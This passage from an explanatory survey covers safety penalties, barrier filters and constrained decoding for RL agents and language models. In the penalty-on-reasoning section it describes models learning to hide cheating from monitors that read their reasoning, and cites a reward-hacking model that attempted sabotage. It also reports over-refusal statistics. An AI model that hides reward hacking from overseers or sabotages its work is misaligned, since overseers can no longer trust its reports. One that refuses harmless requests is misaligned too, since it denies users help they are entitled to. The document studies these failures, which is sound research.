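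The high penalty had a lower error than the conventional barrier filter on both tasks. On the quadrotor, it also beat the hand-designed backup on position but not on speed. The barrier filter was especially restrictive on the quadrotor because its safety condition could use only the drone's thrust, not its rotation. Building in the limit guaranteed safety under the model's assumptions, but whether it gave a better reward than a penalty depended on how restrictive the designer had made the safe set.

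The quadrotor agent also came to depend on its projection, much as the masked agents kept choosing invalid actions once the mask was gone. When the experimenters removed the projection layer after training, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero. An agent trained without the layer was fully safe once it was added, but its tracking was 41% to 45% worse than that of an agent trained with it.

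These guarantees assume that the designer knows how the machine moves. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, a barrier filter averaged 44 violations on the cart. On a four-legged robot, it averaged 17,502, compared with 1,896 for an agent with no safety mechanism. The filter's safety condition must have been wrong for that robot or sometimes impossible for any action to satisfy.

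## What happens when language models are penalized for unwanted behavior?

Harmful text is harder to specify than a robot's speed limit, which is a single number. Nobody can list every text that would help someone launder money, so developers of language models rely heavily on penalties during training. A penalty depends on what a grader detects, so it can miss misbehavior that leaves no visible sign and discourage harmless answers that look bad.

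### How the penalty enters training

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a separate network called the *reward model* learns to score the preferred reply higher. If two replies score 3 and 1, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the first about 88% of the time. The language model then writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

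Safe RLHF, a method from 2024, scores harm separately. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, one network scores helpfulness and another, the *cost model*, scores harm. Training then solves a version of the constrained problem from the first section:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

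The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A Lagrangian weight $\lambda$ rises whenever the average cost exceeds the limit $d$. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also caps this weight, which limits how severe the penalty can become.

The penalty can also come from a fixed rule, like the one for illegal chess moves, or from existing moderation software. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses software that scores a text for several categories of harm, and sets the safety reward to 1 minus the highest score.

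For a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and are equally helpful, but one has a penalty of 2 points. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalized reply ends up about 1.8% as likely as the other ($e^{-2/0.5} = e^{-4}$). A harmful reply that the cost model scores at zero gets no penalty.

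The limit also applies only to the average cost. If safe replies have a cost of −1, harmful ones have a cost of 5, and the limit is 0, a model that gives a harmful reply one time in ten has an average cost of −0.4 and meets the limit.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable weight with a fixed one and penalize only the excess above the threshold. This is the exact penalty from the robot problem. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10, a weight of 1,000 keeps the best policy's average cost no more than 0.01 above the threshold, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any gain in helpfulness. In practice they chose a moderate weight by trial and error. The guarantee still covers only the average cost.

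### What the grader detects

Pandit and colleagues give examples of a cost model reacting to words instead of meaning. In one, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock, and the reply is that nobody can do it without a lockpick, with a suggestion to call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gave 0.70 to a reply that told someone not to target government databases and called the method "dangerous and unethical".

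They then collected 1,000 replies from a model trained with Safe RLHF. The original cost model rated only 94 of them safe. Their own cost model rated 786 safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those. The original cost model must therefore have rated at least 620 of those 714 replies unsafe.

They attribute part of the problem to training on comparisons. Five replies to one prompt give ten pairs to compare but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe". A safe reply that loses to even safer ones can end up with an unsafe score, so their cost model learns only from the labels.

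The reviewers also judged 72 of the 786 replies that the cost model had rated safe, about 9%, to be unsafe. Training with this model would do little to discourage such replies.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a grader more evidence of misbehavior. But penalizing models for that evidence can make it disappear.

Suppose the office agent has to fill in a form with a figure from a colleague. A completed form earns 1 point, and the colleague has a 70% chance of replying in time. The agent could also invent a figure. The grader can't tell an invented figure from a real one, but it subtracts 2 points if the agent's reasoning mentions inventing it. Asking the colleague earns 0.7 points on average. Inventing a figure earns −1 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't, so training favors inventing the figure without mentioning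 it.

OpenAI's reasoning models often stated their plans to cheat in plain words, so a second model could catch them by reading the reasoning. But OpenAI warned in 2025 that models could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving if that reasoning was strongly and directly penalized.

Google later ran into the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

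If the signs in the solutions track shortcuts one for one, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Counting only the words would have suggested that cheating had fallen by more than half.

This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning out of the grading, the cheating terms stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline. That comparison covers only the wording, so the rise in cheating itself may have had another cause, such as the reward that shortcuts earned. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such a method could help separate these explanations.

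Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who follow this policy can still use the reasoning to detect misbehavior.

### Refusing harmless requests

A barrier keeps a robot from reaching speeds that would have been safe. Language models have a fault that looks similar, called *over-refusal*, in which they turn down harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal in 21 models with downloadable weights, none of them among today's strongest. The table gives results for five models on toxic requests and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

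| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Llama-3-8B refused to help a user with a website about debatable topics and freedom of speech. It also refused to respond to someone who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. The problem can be worse in models that take spoken requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%.

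Pushing a single model toward refusal tends to make it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that add a "refusal" direction to a model's internal activity at increasing strengths. Both refusal rates start at 50%, by the design of the test, and both rise. The gap between them is widest at intermediate strengths and closes at high strengths. However, these experiments steer a model after training and do not vary a penalty weight.

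Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.62% to 8.61% on another test across three generations of small Llama models, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Because unsafe answers were already so rare, the additional refusals could have prevented very little harm.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) has the nearest parallel to a barrier. The researchers removed the harmful wording from harmful training requests, leaving harmless text such as a plea for help. Models often refused the remaining text too, but did so less often as the researchers rephrased it to be less like the original requests.

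But a barrier acts on the true distance to the limit, while these models respond to how closely a request resembles a harmful one. A statement of pride in being Jewish is not harmful, even if it shares words with some harmful requests. Keeping farther from a limit should also make a robot safer, but a language model that refuses more harmless requests is not necessarily safer. Airavata refused two-fifths of harmless requests and still answered more than a tenth of toxic ones unsafely. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two failure rates was −0.03, so how often a model refuses harmless requests gives almost no indication of how safe it is.

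Better grading can reduce both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, whereas changing a robot's barrier weight can only move it closer to its limit or farther away. Pandit and colleagues tested their model on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). By human judgment, the Safe RLHF model correctly refused 179 unsafe prompts and correctly answered 221 safe ones, while Pandit and colleagues' model correctly refused 191 and correctly answered 225.

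Over-refusal is therefore more like the problem in the survival game Craftax, where agents that had learned not to descend in most places also avoided descending at ladders. Language models that learn to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

Kim and Kumar try to reduce this by teaching a model to consider harmful readings of a request before it answers. On harmful prompts, they reward harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap, and safety in the final answer. When they applied the combined reward to the whole text, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training became stable only when they applied each reward to its own part of the text. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among the open models of similar size they compared.

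### What penalties can do that built-in limits can't

A mask can only allow or forbid an action, while a penalty can reflect how bad the action is. The company could take 1 point from the office agent for revealing a customer's job title and 100 points for revealing a medical record.

Penalties can also cover outcomes that nobody listed in advance. When Pandit and colleagues asked how to launder money through a business, the Safe RLHF model replied that this was highly illegal and not recommended, then explained that it could be done by moving the money through a series of accounts. A cost model that scores the complete reply might catch this, while a filter that looks for a refusal at the start would let it through.

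A penalized agent can still break a rule when an exception is justified. Suppose a customer collapses at a company event and the ambulance crew asks about allergies in the customer's record. An office agent with no way to send records outside can't help, but a penalized agent can if its training gave enough weight to helping in an emergency. The grader has to recognize such exceptions, though, and Pandit and colleagues deliberately label any potentially harmful information as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. The ability to break a rule also lets an agent accept a 100-point penalty to finish a 150-point task.

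An agent trained with a penalty may also learn an aversion that carries over to new situations, whereas one trained under a mask learns no aversion to the masked action. Over-refusal is evidence of carry-over, although in that case the aversion applies too broadly. Pandit and colleagues report a more useful kind. They tested 120 *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around a model's training, and used none of them in training. Their model answered 106 safely, compared with 22 for the Safe RLHF model. They scored the answers with the cost model they had trained against, which favors their model. Human judges saw a smaller difference, preferring Pandit and colleagues' model for harmlessness in 59% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The two models were also trained with different cost models and different types of penalty, so the results don't show which change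 helped.

Safety training in one setting also does not always carry over to another. Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. They then gave it safety training on ordinary chat prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave when it acted as an agent. Similarly, an office agent that learned from chats to refuse requests for customer records may still send the records once it has access to a mailbox and a database.

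## How does a grammar change what a language model says?

A penalty makes an unwanted text less likely, while a grammar can rule it out. Developers usually add the grammar after training, using *constrained decoding*, which blocks forbidden tokens as the model writes. This gives tight control over the form of the output, but it also changes the relative likelihood of the permitted texts, and a text that the model would almost never have written can become the most likely one.

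### How constrained decoding works

Suppose the office agent must answer with a JSON object. Before the model writes each token, a program called a parser reads the text so far and tracks its place in the grammar. The parser lists every next token that leaves some way to finish a valid text. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. It draws the next token from these adjusted probabilities.

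At the first step, the model might assign a probability of 2% to an opening brace and 98% to words such as "Sure". If the grammar requires a brace, the brace's probability rises to 100%. The software also allows the token that ends the text only once the text is complete.

Tokens rarely line up with the symbols of a grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formula language with the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". A model may write the first two letters as separate tokens. The parser moves forward only after a whole operator, so a companion program, the lexer, keeps track of the unfinished one. After "bv", the lexer allows "a", "l" and "o" but blocks "x".

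Masking adds little time. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, measured 1.83 milliseconds per token with masking and 1.69 without. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained writing for three programming languages and JSON. The way a designer writes the grammar can affect speed more. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove that two grammars describing the same texts always block the same tokens. But in software that stores every possible reading of the text, the work per token may grow with the square of the text's length under one grammar and stay constant under the other.

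### Masking is not the same as conditioning

The most faithful way to get a valid text from a model is *rejection sampling*, which lets the model write freely, discards invalid texts and keeps the first valid one. This samples from the model's own distribution, conditioned on the text being valid, so a valid text that the model writes twice as often as another is still twice as likely after filtering. Masking one token at a time generally produces a different distribution.

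Dang and colleagues show this with a model that writes three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rule is that exactly one bit must be 1, so the valid strings are 001, 010 and 100. Without the mask, the model writes these three equally often, so each should have a probability of 1/3 under the rule. But the mask blocks nothing at the first bit, since both 0 and 1 can still lead to a valid string. Half the strings therefore start with 1, and the mask forces all of these to become 100. The other half split evenly between 001 and 010, so 100 has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

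The error can be much larger. Özgü and colleagues describe a five-bit version in which the valid strings are 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. Each of the 17 should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, half of the generated strings still start with 0, and each of these has to become 00000, so that string has a probability of 1/2, more than eight times too high.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in ordinary programming. A model has to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix, using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. Its first choice, with a probability of 57%, is `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer includes. Its second, at 19%, is the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. An unrelated function, `matrix_power`, has a probability of only 0.2%. The mask allows the model to begin with "matrix", because several valid names start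 that way. It then blocks "rank", which has a probability of more than 99% at that point. The model then writes `matrix_power` 58% of the time and the correct name only 20% of the time.

A similar mistake could defeat the purpose of a safety rule. Suppose the office agent's grammar permits only staff addresses. Without the grammar, the agent would send a file to Maria at a supplier 60% of the time, to its colleague Tom 39.8% of the time, and to a different Maria, who works at the company, 0.2% of the time. If addresses begin with the first name, the mask lets the agent write "maria" and then blocks the supplier's domain. The file now goes to the wrong Maria 60.2% of the time, although conditioning would send it to her only 0.5% of the time. The file stays inside the company but may reach someone who has no right to see it. The rescaling alone causes this shift, without any reward or training.

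### The missing factor

To condition correctly, the software would need to know how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely after the text $x$, finishes with a valid text. The probability that it writes token $v$ next and then finishes validly is $p(v \mid x)\,h(xv)$. Dividing by the total probability of finishing validly gives

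$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

Mathematicians call this a Doob $h$-transform. In the three-bit example, a string starting with 0 ends validly half the time, one starting with 1 does so a quarter of the time, and the overall rate is 3/8. The correct probability of starting with 1 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1/4}{3/8} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Masking ignores differences in $h(xv)$ among the permitted tokens, however small some of the values are. Alpay and Senturk prove that a masked step is correct only if $h(xv)$ is the same for every permitted token. They also bound the error, measured by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The bound is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest $h(xv)$ to the smallest among the permitted tokens. For the first of the five bits, the values are 1 and 1/16, so the bound is $\log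 16$, or about 2.77. The actual divergence is about 0.75.

Computing $h$ exactly is impractical because it requires summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about $10^{90}$ continuations. A parser can identify the valid ones, but their probabilities have to come from the language model. Rejection sampling avoids the calculation but needs $1/h$ attempts on average, where $h$ is the chance of a valid text from the start. That is about two attempts in the five-bit example, but 1,000 if only one in 1,000 of the model's outputs follows the required format.

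### Feasible mass and the log barrier

A simpler quantity is available at every step. The *feasible mass* $\alpha$ is the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens before the software blocks the others. Since masking divides each permitted token's probability by $\alpha$, the masked distribution $q$ equals $p/\alpha$ on those tokens. Its KL divergence from the model's original distribution is

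$$\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{1}{\alpha} = \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The distortion is 0.69 when the feasible mass is one half, 4.6 when it is one hundredth, and 13.8 when it is one millionth. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) adds these amounts over a whole text and calls the total a "projection tax".

The expression $-\log\alpha$ has the same form as a log barrier, with feasible mass in place of slack, and both grow without bound as that quantity approaches zero. But a log barrier is part of the score, so it would push a model in training to keep its feasible mass high. Here $-\log\alpha$ only measures how much the software has distorted the model's output. Because the model's weights are fixed, the distortion can be 13.8 at every opening brace without the model ever learning to start with one.

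Masking multiplies the probability of each valid text by $1/\alpha$ at every step, so it favors the texts that needed the most forcing. In the five-bit example, 00000 has a feasible mass $\alpha$ of one half at four steps, which makes it 16 times more likely than in free writing, while strings that start with 1 are no more likely. A large distortion doesn't always bias the choice among valid texts, though. If every valid text starts with the same brace, forcing the brace affects them all equally.

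The five-bit distortion averages 1.39 per string. Of this, 0.63 would remain even with perfect conditioning, because the rule excludes 15 of the 32 strings. The other 0.75 is avoidable bias (the parts do not sum exactly to the total because of rounding).

### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Several methods try to reduce this bias by estimating $h$. Park and colleagues proposed one in 2024 and called $h$ the "expected future grammaticality", according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). Their method first assumes that every permitted token will lead to a valid ending, which is equivalent to ordinary masking. It then records how much probability the grammar blocked along each text and lowers its estimates accordingly. In the five-bit example, a single string that starts with 0 corrects the estimate for 0 from 1 to 1/16, so the next string has only a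 1 in 17 chance of starting with 0.

The correction comes too late for the first output, though, and most grammars have far more dead ends than this one. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the method has to discover each error before it can avoid it, and that the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. In later comparisons in *AdapTrack* and by Özgü and colleagues, the method on average came no closer to the correct distribution than plain masking did. It was so slow that Özgü and colleagues had to stop it at 100 samples per grammar. With a full grammar for the database language SQL, it took about 84 minutes to produce one text.

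AdapTrack corrects the text while writing it. Once the parser has blocked "rank" in the PyTorch example, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of beginning with "matrix", which falls from 60% to 0.55%. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60, or about 1%, and otherwise goes back and chooses a different beginning. Li, Li and colleagues prove that the texts explored in this way have the correct relative probabilities. For branches it hasn't explored, AdapTrack still assumes a valid ending.

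To test this, they asked models for functions whose names had changed between versions of the TensorFlow library. With the newer version, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B chose the right name 11% of the time with masking and 51% with AdapTrack. The gains were much smaller on general programming tasks, at most 5 percentage points on the first attempt. AdapTrack usually needed to go back only a few tokens.

Dang and colleagues build on *sequential Monte Carlo*, which generates several candidate texts at once. After each token, the software weights every candidate by its feasible mass, then copies high-weight candidates and drops low-weight ones. In the five-bit example, a candidate that starts with 0 loses half its weight at each later step. The result approaches the correct distribution as the number of candidates grows, but with few candidates the starting proportions still strongly affect it.

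They improve those proportions in two ways. One is a stricter mask that blocks any token from which the text can no longer finish within its token limit. The other adds a hidden Markov model, a small statistical model that they train to imitate the language model's output. This model is simple enough for the software to calculate its chance of a valid ending exactly and use that as an estimate of $h$. The setup takes up to about five GPU-hours. With only one candidate, though, adding the hidden Markov model lowered accuracy on SQL queries from 59.8% to 56.2%.

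Özgü and colleagues estimate $h$ with less computation. They have the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask, label each one valid or invalid, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the parser's position, the lexer's position and the next token. During writing, the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by the classifier's estimate. Two texts at the same place in the grammar get the same estimate even if the model would continue them differently, so the method doesn't guarantee the correct distribution. On 12 of 14 formula grammars, the simpler version of the classifier was at least as close to the correct distribution as masking. It was closer on three of four SQL queries, but masking was clearly better on the fourth, which joined two tables.

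### Drafting first

All these corrections aim to restore the model's own preferences among valid texts, and those preferences can be wrong. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ in a format with room only for the final answer. Under the mask, it answered 27 instead of the correct 14. The first step, dividing 81 by 3, gives 27, so the model may have had no room to finish the calculation, a problem that correcting the sampling would not fix.

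To fix this, they let the model write a draft without the mask, then add the draft to its input and have it write the answer again with the mask on. This raises the feasible mass, because a model that has already solved the problem is more likely to write in the required format. The draft also gives the model room to work through the problem. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the method isn't designed to reproduce the original distribution.

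In tests on six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, drafting outperformed masking for every model and task. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 15% to 39% with the smallest model and from 86% to 95% with the largest. Masking was sometimes useful too. On a formal logic task, masked models scored between 15% and 23%, while models given only instructions about the format scored 1% or less.

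Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the format instructions caused the loss of accuracy. On harder mathematics problems, they compared a plain prompt, a prompt that described the format, and the second prompt with masking. Describing the format reduced accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points, and masking reduced it by a further 9 to 28. They attribute this further loss mainly to the rescaling of probabilities when feasible mass is low. But if the format has no room for working, as in the equation example, the mask also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

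### Training under the grammar

A developer can also train the model to write well within a particular grammar. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, without giving the model correct answers to learn from. For each input, the model writes three texts under the grammar, and *beam search*, which follows several promising beginnings at once, produces a fourth. Training then raises the probability of texts that score better than the others in their group.

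A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on two things. The first is how likely the copy would be to write the output without a mask, so valid text that the mask had to force heavily gets a low score. The second is how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the output, which discourages vague answers. Weighted equally, the two parts together beat ordinary masking in all nine combinations of model and task, which neither part did alone. On one task that involved finding names in text, training an 8-billion-parameter model on reconstruction alone reduced its task score from 0.75 to 0.60.

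During training, the software samples with the mask on but updates the model's unmasked probabilities. This is the naive masking from the game experiments, but it is useful here because a properly masked update gives blocked tokens no gradient. Tuccio and colleagues tested with the grammar on, so their results don't show whether the trained models would follow it unaided. Training is also specific to one grammar, and beam search with the untrained model was still slightly better at finding names.

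The table compares the costs and results of these methods. Each group used different tasks and models, so the gains are not directly comparable.

| Method | Guarantee beyond valid form | Added cost | Change compared with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: learning from earlier samples | Correct proportions in the limit of unlimited samples | Over 5 times as long per text on formula grammars | No average gain in two comparisons |
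| Li, Li and colleagues: going back | Correct proportions among explored texts | 20% to 60% more model calls | Correct function names in real code rose from 36% to 49% with one model |
| Dang and colleagues: stricter mask | Finishes within the token budget | 10% more time per token than free writing, for each candidate | SQL accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.0% with eight candidates |
| Dang and colleagues: mask plus statistical model | Finishes within the token budget | 3 to 10 times as long per token, plus setup | SQL accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight candidates |
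| Özgü and colleagues: classifier | None | Almost none after a few minutes of training | Average KL divergence fell from 0.16 to 0.04 on formula grammars |
| Reddy and colleagues: drafting | None | One extra free-form answer | Average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5% |
| Tuccio and colleagues: training | None | Retraining for each grammar, nothing extra in use | Scores rose by 9.8 points on average |

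### What the grammar guarantees

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a text only if the text ends. Alpay and Senturk prove that a masked text is valid once the model writes the end token. Until then, the text is only a beginning that could become valid. The model may keep opening braces and never close them, and the mask will allow every step. When Dang and colleagues limited function calls to 128 tokens, about 5% of outputs from ordinary masking with several candidates were invalid JSON, and their stricter mask reduced this to zero.

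Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, extend the guarantee from a program's form to its execution. Their system writes scripts for a video game while the game is running, so a faulty script could crash it. The parser tracks which variables exist and their types, and blocks any token that would misuse them. They also removed features such as recursive function calls from the scripting language and limited how many times a loop can run. They prove that, with these restrictions, every completed script will run to the end without an error.

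However, the model may never stop writing. In their experiments, the method failed only when the model repeated itself indefinitely, and they stopped it after 1,500 tokens. They explain that a model can get a rule slightly wrong, and the mask then forces it to a point where it can't continue sensibly. A program that receives masked output therefore still has to check that the text is complete.

The guarantee also depends on the software and on the rules it enforces. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other masking tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs. Rules can also be too strict. In one test by Li, Li and colleagues, the model StarCoder2 solved 57% of programming problems without a mask, but only 52% when a type checker blocked tokens and 54% with AdapTrack. They attribute the drop to limitations of the checker, which must have rejected some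 correct programs.

Even a perfect grammar can't prevent errors that depend on facts outside its rules. The answer 27 was valid JSON, and the wrong Maria had a valid staff address. If the office agent's grammar restricts the recipient but not the message, the agent can still send a colleague an invented sales figure or the complete customer table.

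## What does an agent do when every output must fit a schema?

A schema usually describes the answer a program expects. But an agent may also need to look something up, work through a problem, or report that it can't answer. If the schema has no place for these actions, constrained decoding blocks them along with malformed text, and the program receives a valid object even when the agent needed to do something other than answer.

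### Tool calls that the mask blocks

In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) describe a commercial agent that stopped using its tools once its developers required its answers to fit a JSON schema. To find out why, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model, and six models with downloadable weights and 20 to 397 billion parameters. Each model was told to search the web and a product database, then analyze an inquiry from a lighting importer. The researchers ran this task five times under each of three conditions.

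With tools alone, all seven models called a tool in every run. With both tools and a schema, GPT-5.4-mini still called a tool in every run, but the other six never did. With the schema alone, all seven produced valid JSON, apart from one failed run. Five runs of one task is a small test, but more than 200 other queries to one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the same result.

The size of the schema made no difference, since one to three fields were enough to stop the tool calls. Li and colleagues told the models they had to use tools and turned on a setting that is supposed to force a tool call, but the rate of tool calls stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero after they fine-tuned a model on up to 6,000 examples.

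The serving software offers a better explanation. A Qwen model starts a tool call with a tag whose first character is "<", while a JSON object has to start with a brace. Li and colleagues traced how one server, SGLang, turns the schema into a mask, and found that the mask blocks the tag. The mask overrides whatever the model prefers, so no prompt or fine-tuning can bring the tag back. (They write that "<" is never valid in JSON. A text value can in fact contain it, but a tag written there would be part of the answer.)

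Li and colleagues got the same result on a second server, vLLM, and took this as evidence that the model itself contributes. But both servers used the same grammar engine, so this comparison can't separate the model's effect from the software's. The researchers also traced the mask only for Qwen's tags and could not see how GPT-5.4-mini's server avoids the problem.

The blocked models still had to fill in the fields. GPT-OSS-20B left some of them empty. Qwen3.5-122B described the buyer's background as "Simulated Web Search Results". In some outputs, the models wrote that a search was needed, but no search followed.

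Li and colleagues fixed this by calling the model twice, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema and no tools. The share of sessions with a tool call rose from zero to 100%, and every final answer was valid. The fix requires an extra model call. They suggest that server developers add a grammar that permits either a tool call or a final answer, which could avoid the extra call.

### Field names as instructions

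A schema also adds text to the model's context. In JSON, a field's name comes before its value, so the name is already in the context when the model writes the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested whether the wording of the name matters in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The models solved grade-school math problems in a format with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Le named the reasoning field either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The prompt described the schema and the mask enforced it, so the long name could appear in the prompt, the mask, or both. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

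| Model | Short name throughout | Long name in mask only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

Changing the name only in the mask helped five of the seven models and hurt two. The prompt then showed one name while the mask forced another, and this mismatch may explain some of the harm. When the prompt and mask used the same name, the long name beat the short one for six of the seven models, by 3 to 14 percentage points.

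The long name is not reliably better, though. On harder mathematics, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, but forcing the long name cut the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 41.8% to 24.0%. On the easier problems, the same change raised this model's accuracy by 6 points when it always chose the most probable token, but lowered it by 13 points when it sampled tokens at random. A developer who renames a field therefore has reason to test the agent again, even if the permitted values stay the same.

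### Does a required format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML. The company behind Outlines, a constrained-decoding library, replied with *Say What You Mean* (Kurt). According to a 2024 post on dylancastillo.co, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the reply showed that poor prompts and unfair comparisons explained most of the result for one Llama model. The post agrees that the original study had major flaws but still concludes that a required format can hurt performance.

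Part of the disagreement comes from combining the effect of asking for a format in the prompt with the effect of enforcing it with a mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured them separately. On mathematics, science and logic problems, six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Formatted answers were also usually shorter, which suggests that the models wrote out less of their reasoning.

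The request did not lower the scores of three newer closed models on average. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 points lower on mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It wrote text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged.

A model can solve far fewer problems when the required format leaves no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o solved 17% of hard mathematics problems when the requested JSON had only an answer field, and 59% when it also had a field for reasoning. A long schema can also use up the output length that the model needs for reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with a detailed schema, largely because half its answers hit the length limit, and recovered to 84.0% when Fan raised the limit. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34% without reaching the limit, so the limit doesn't fully explain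 these drops. None of these experiments used a grammar mask.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask on the final answer does no harm under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the grammar must permit the correct answer $y^*$. Masking then changes the probability of that answer from $p(y^*)$ to

$$\frac{p(y^*)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T} \ge p(y^*)$$

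where $\alpha_t$ is the feasible mass at step $t$. Since no feasible mass exceeds 1, the correct answer can only become more likely.

This fits the PyTorch example, but there masking increased the chance of a wrong function name far more than the chance of the correct one. The proof treats an invalid answer and a valid but wrong answer as equally bad, even though a program can reject the invalid answer and will probably act on the valid one.

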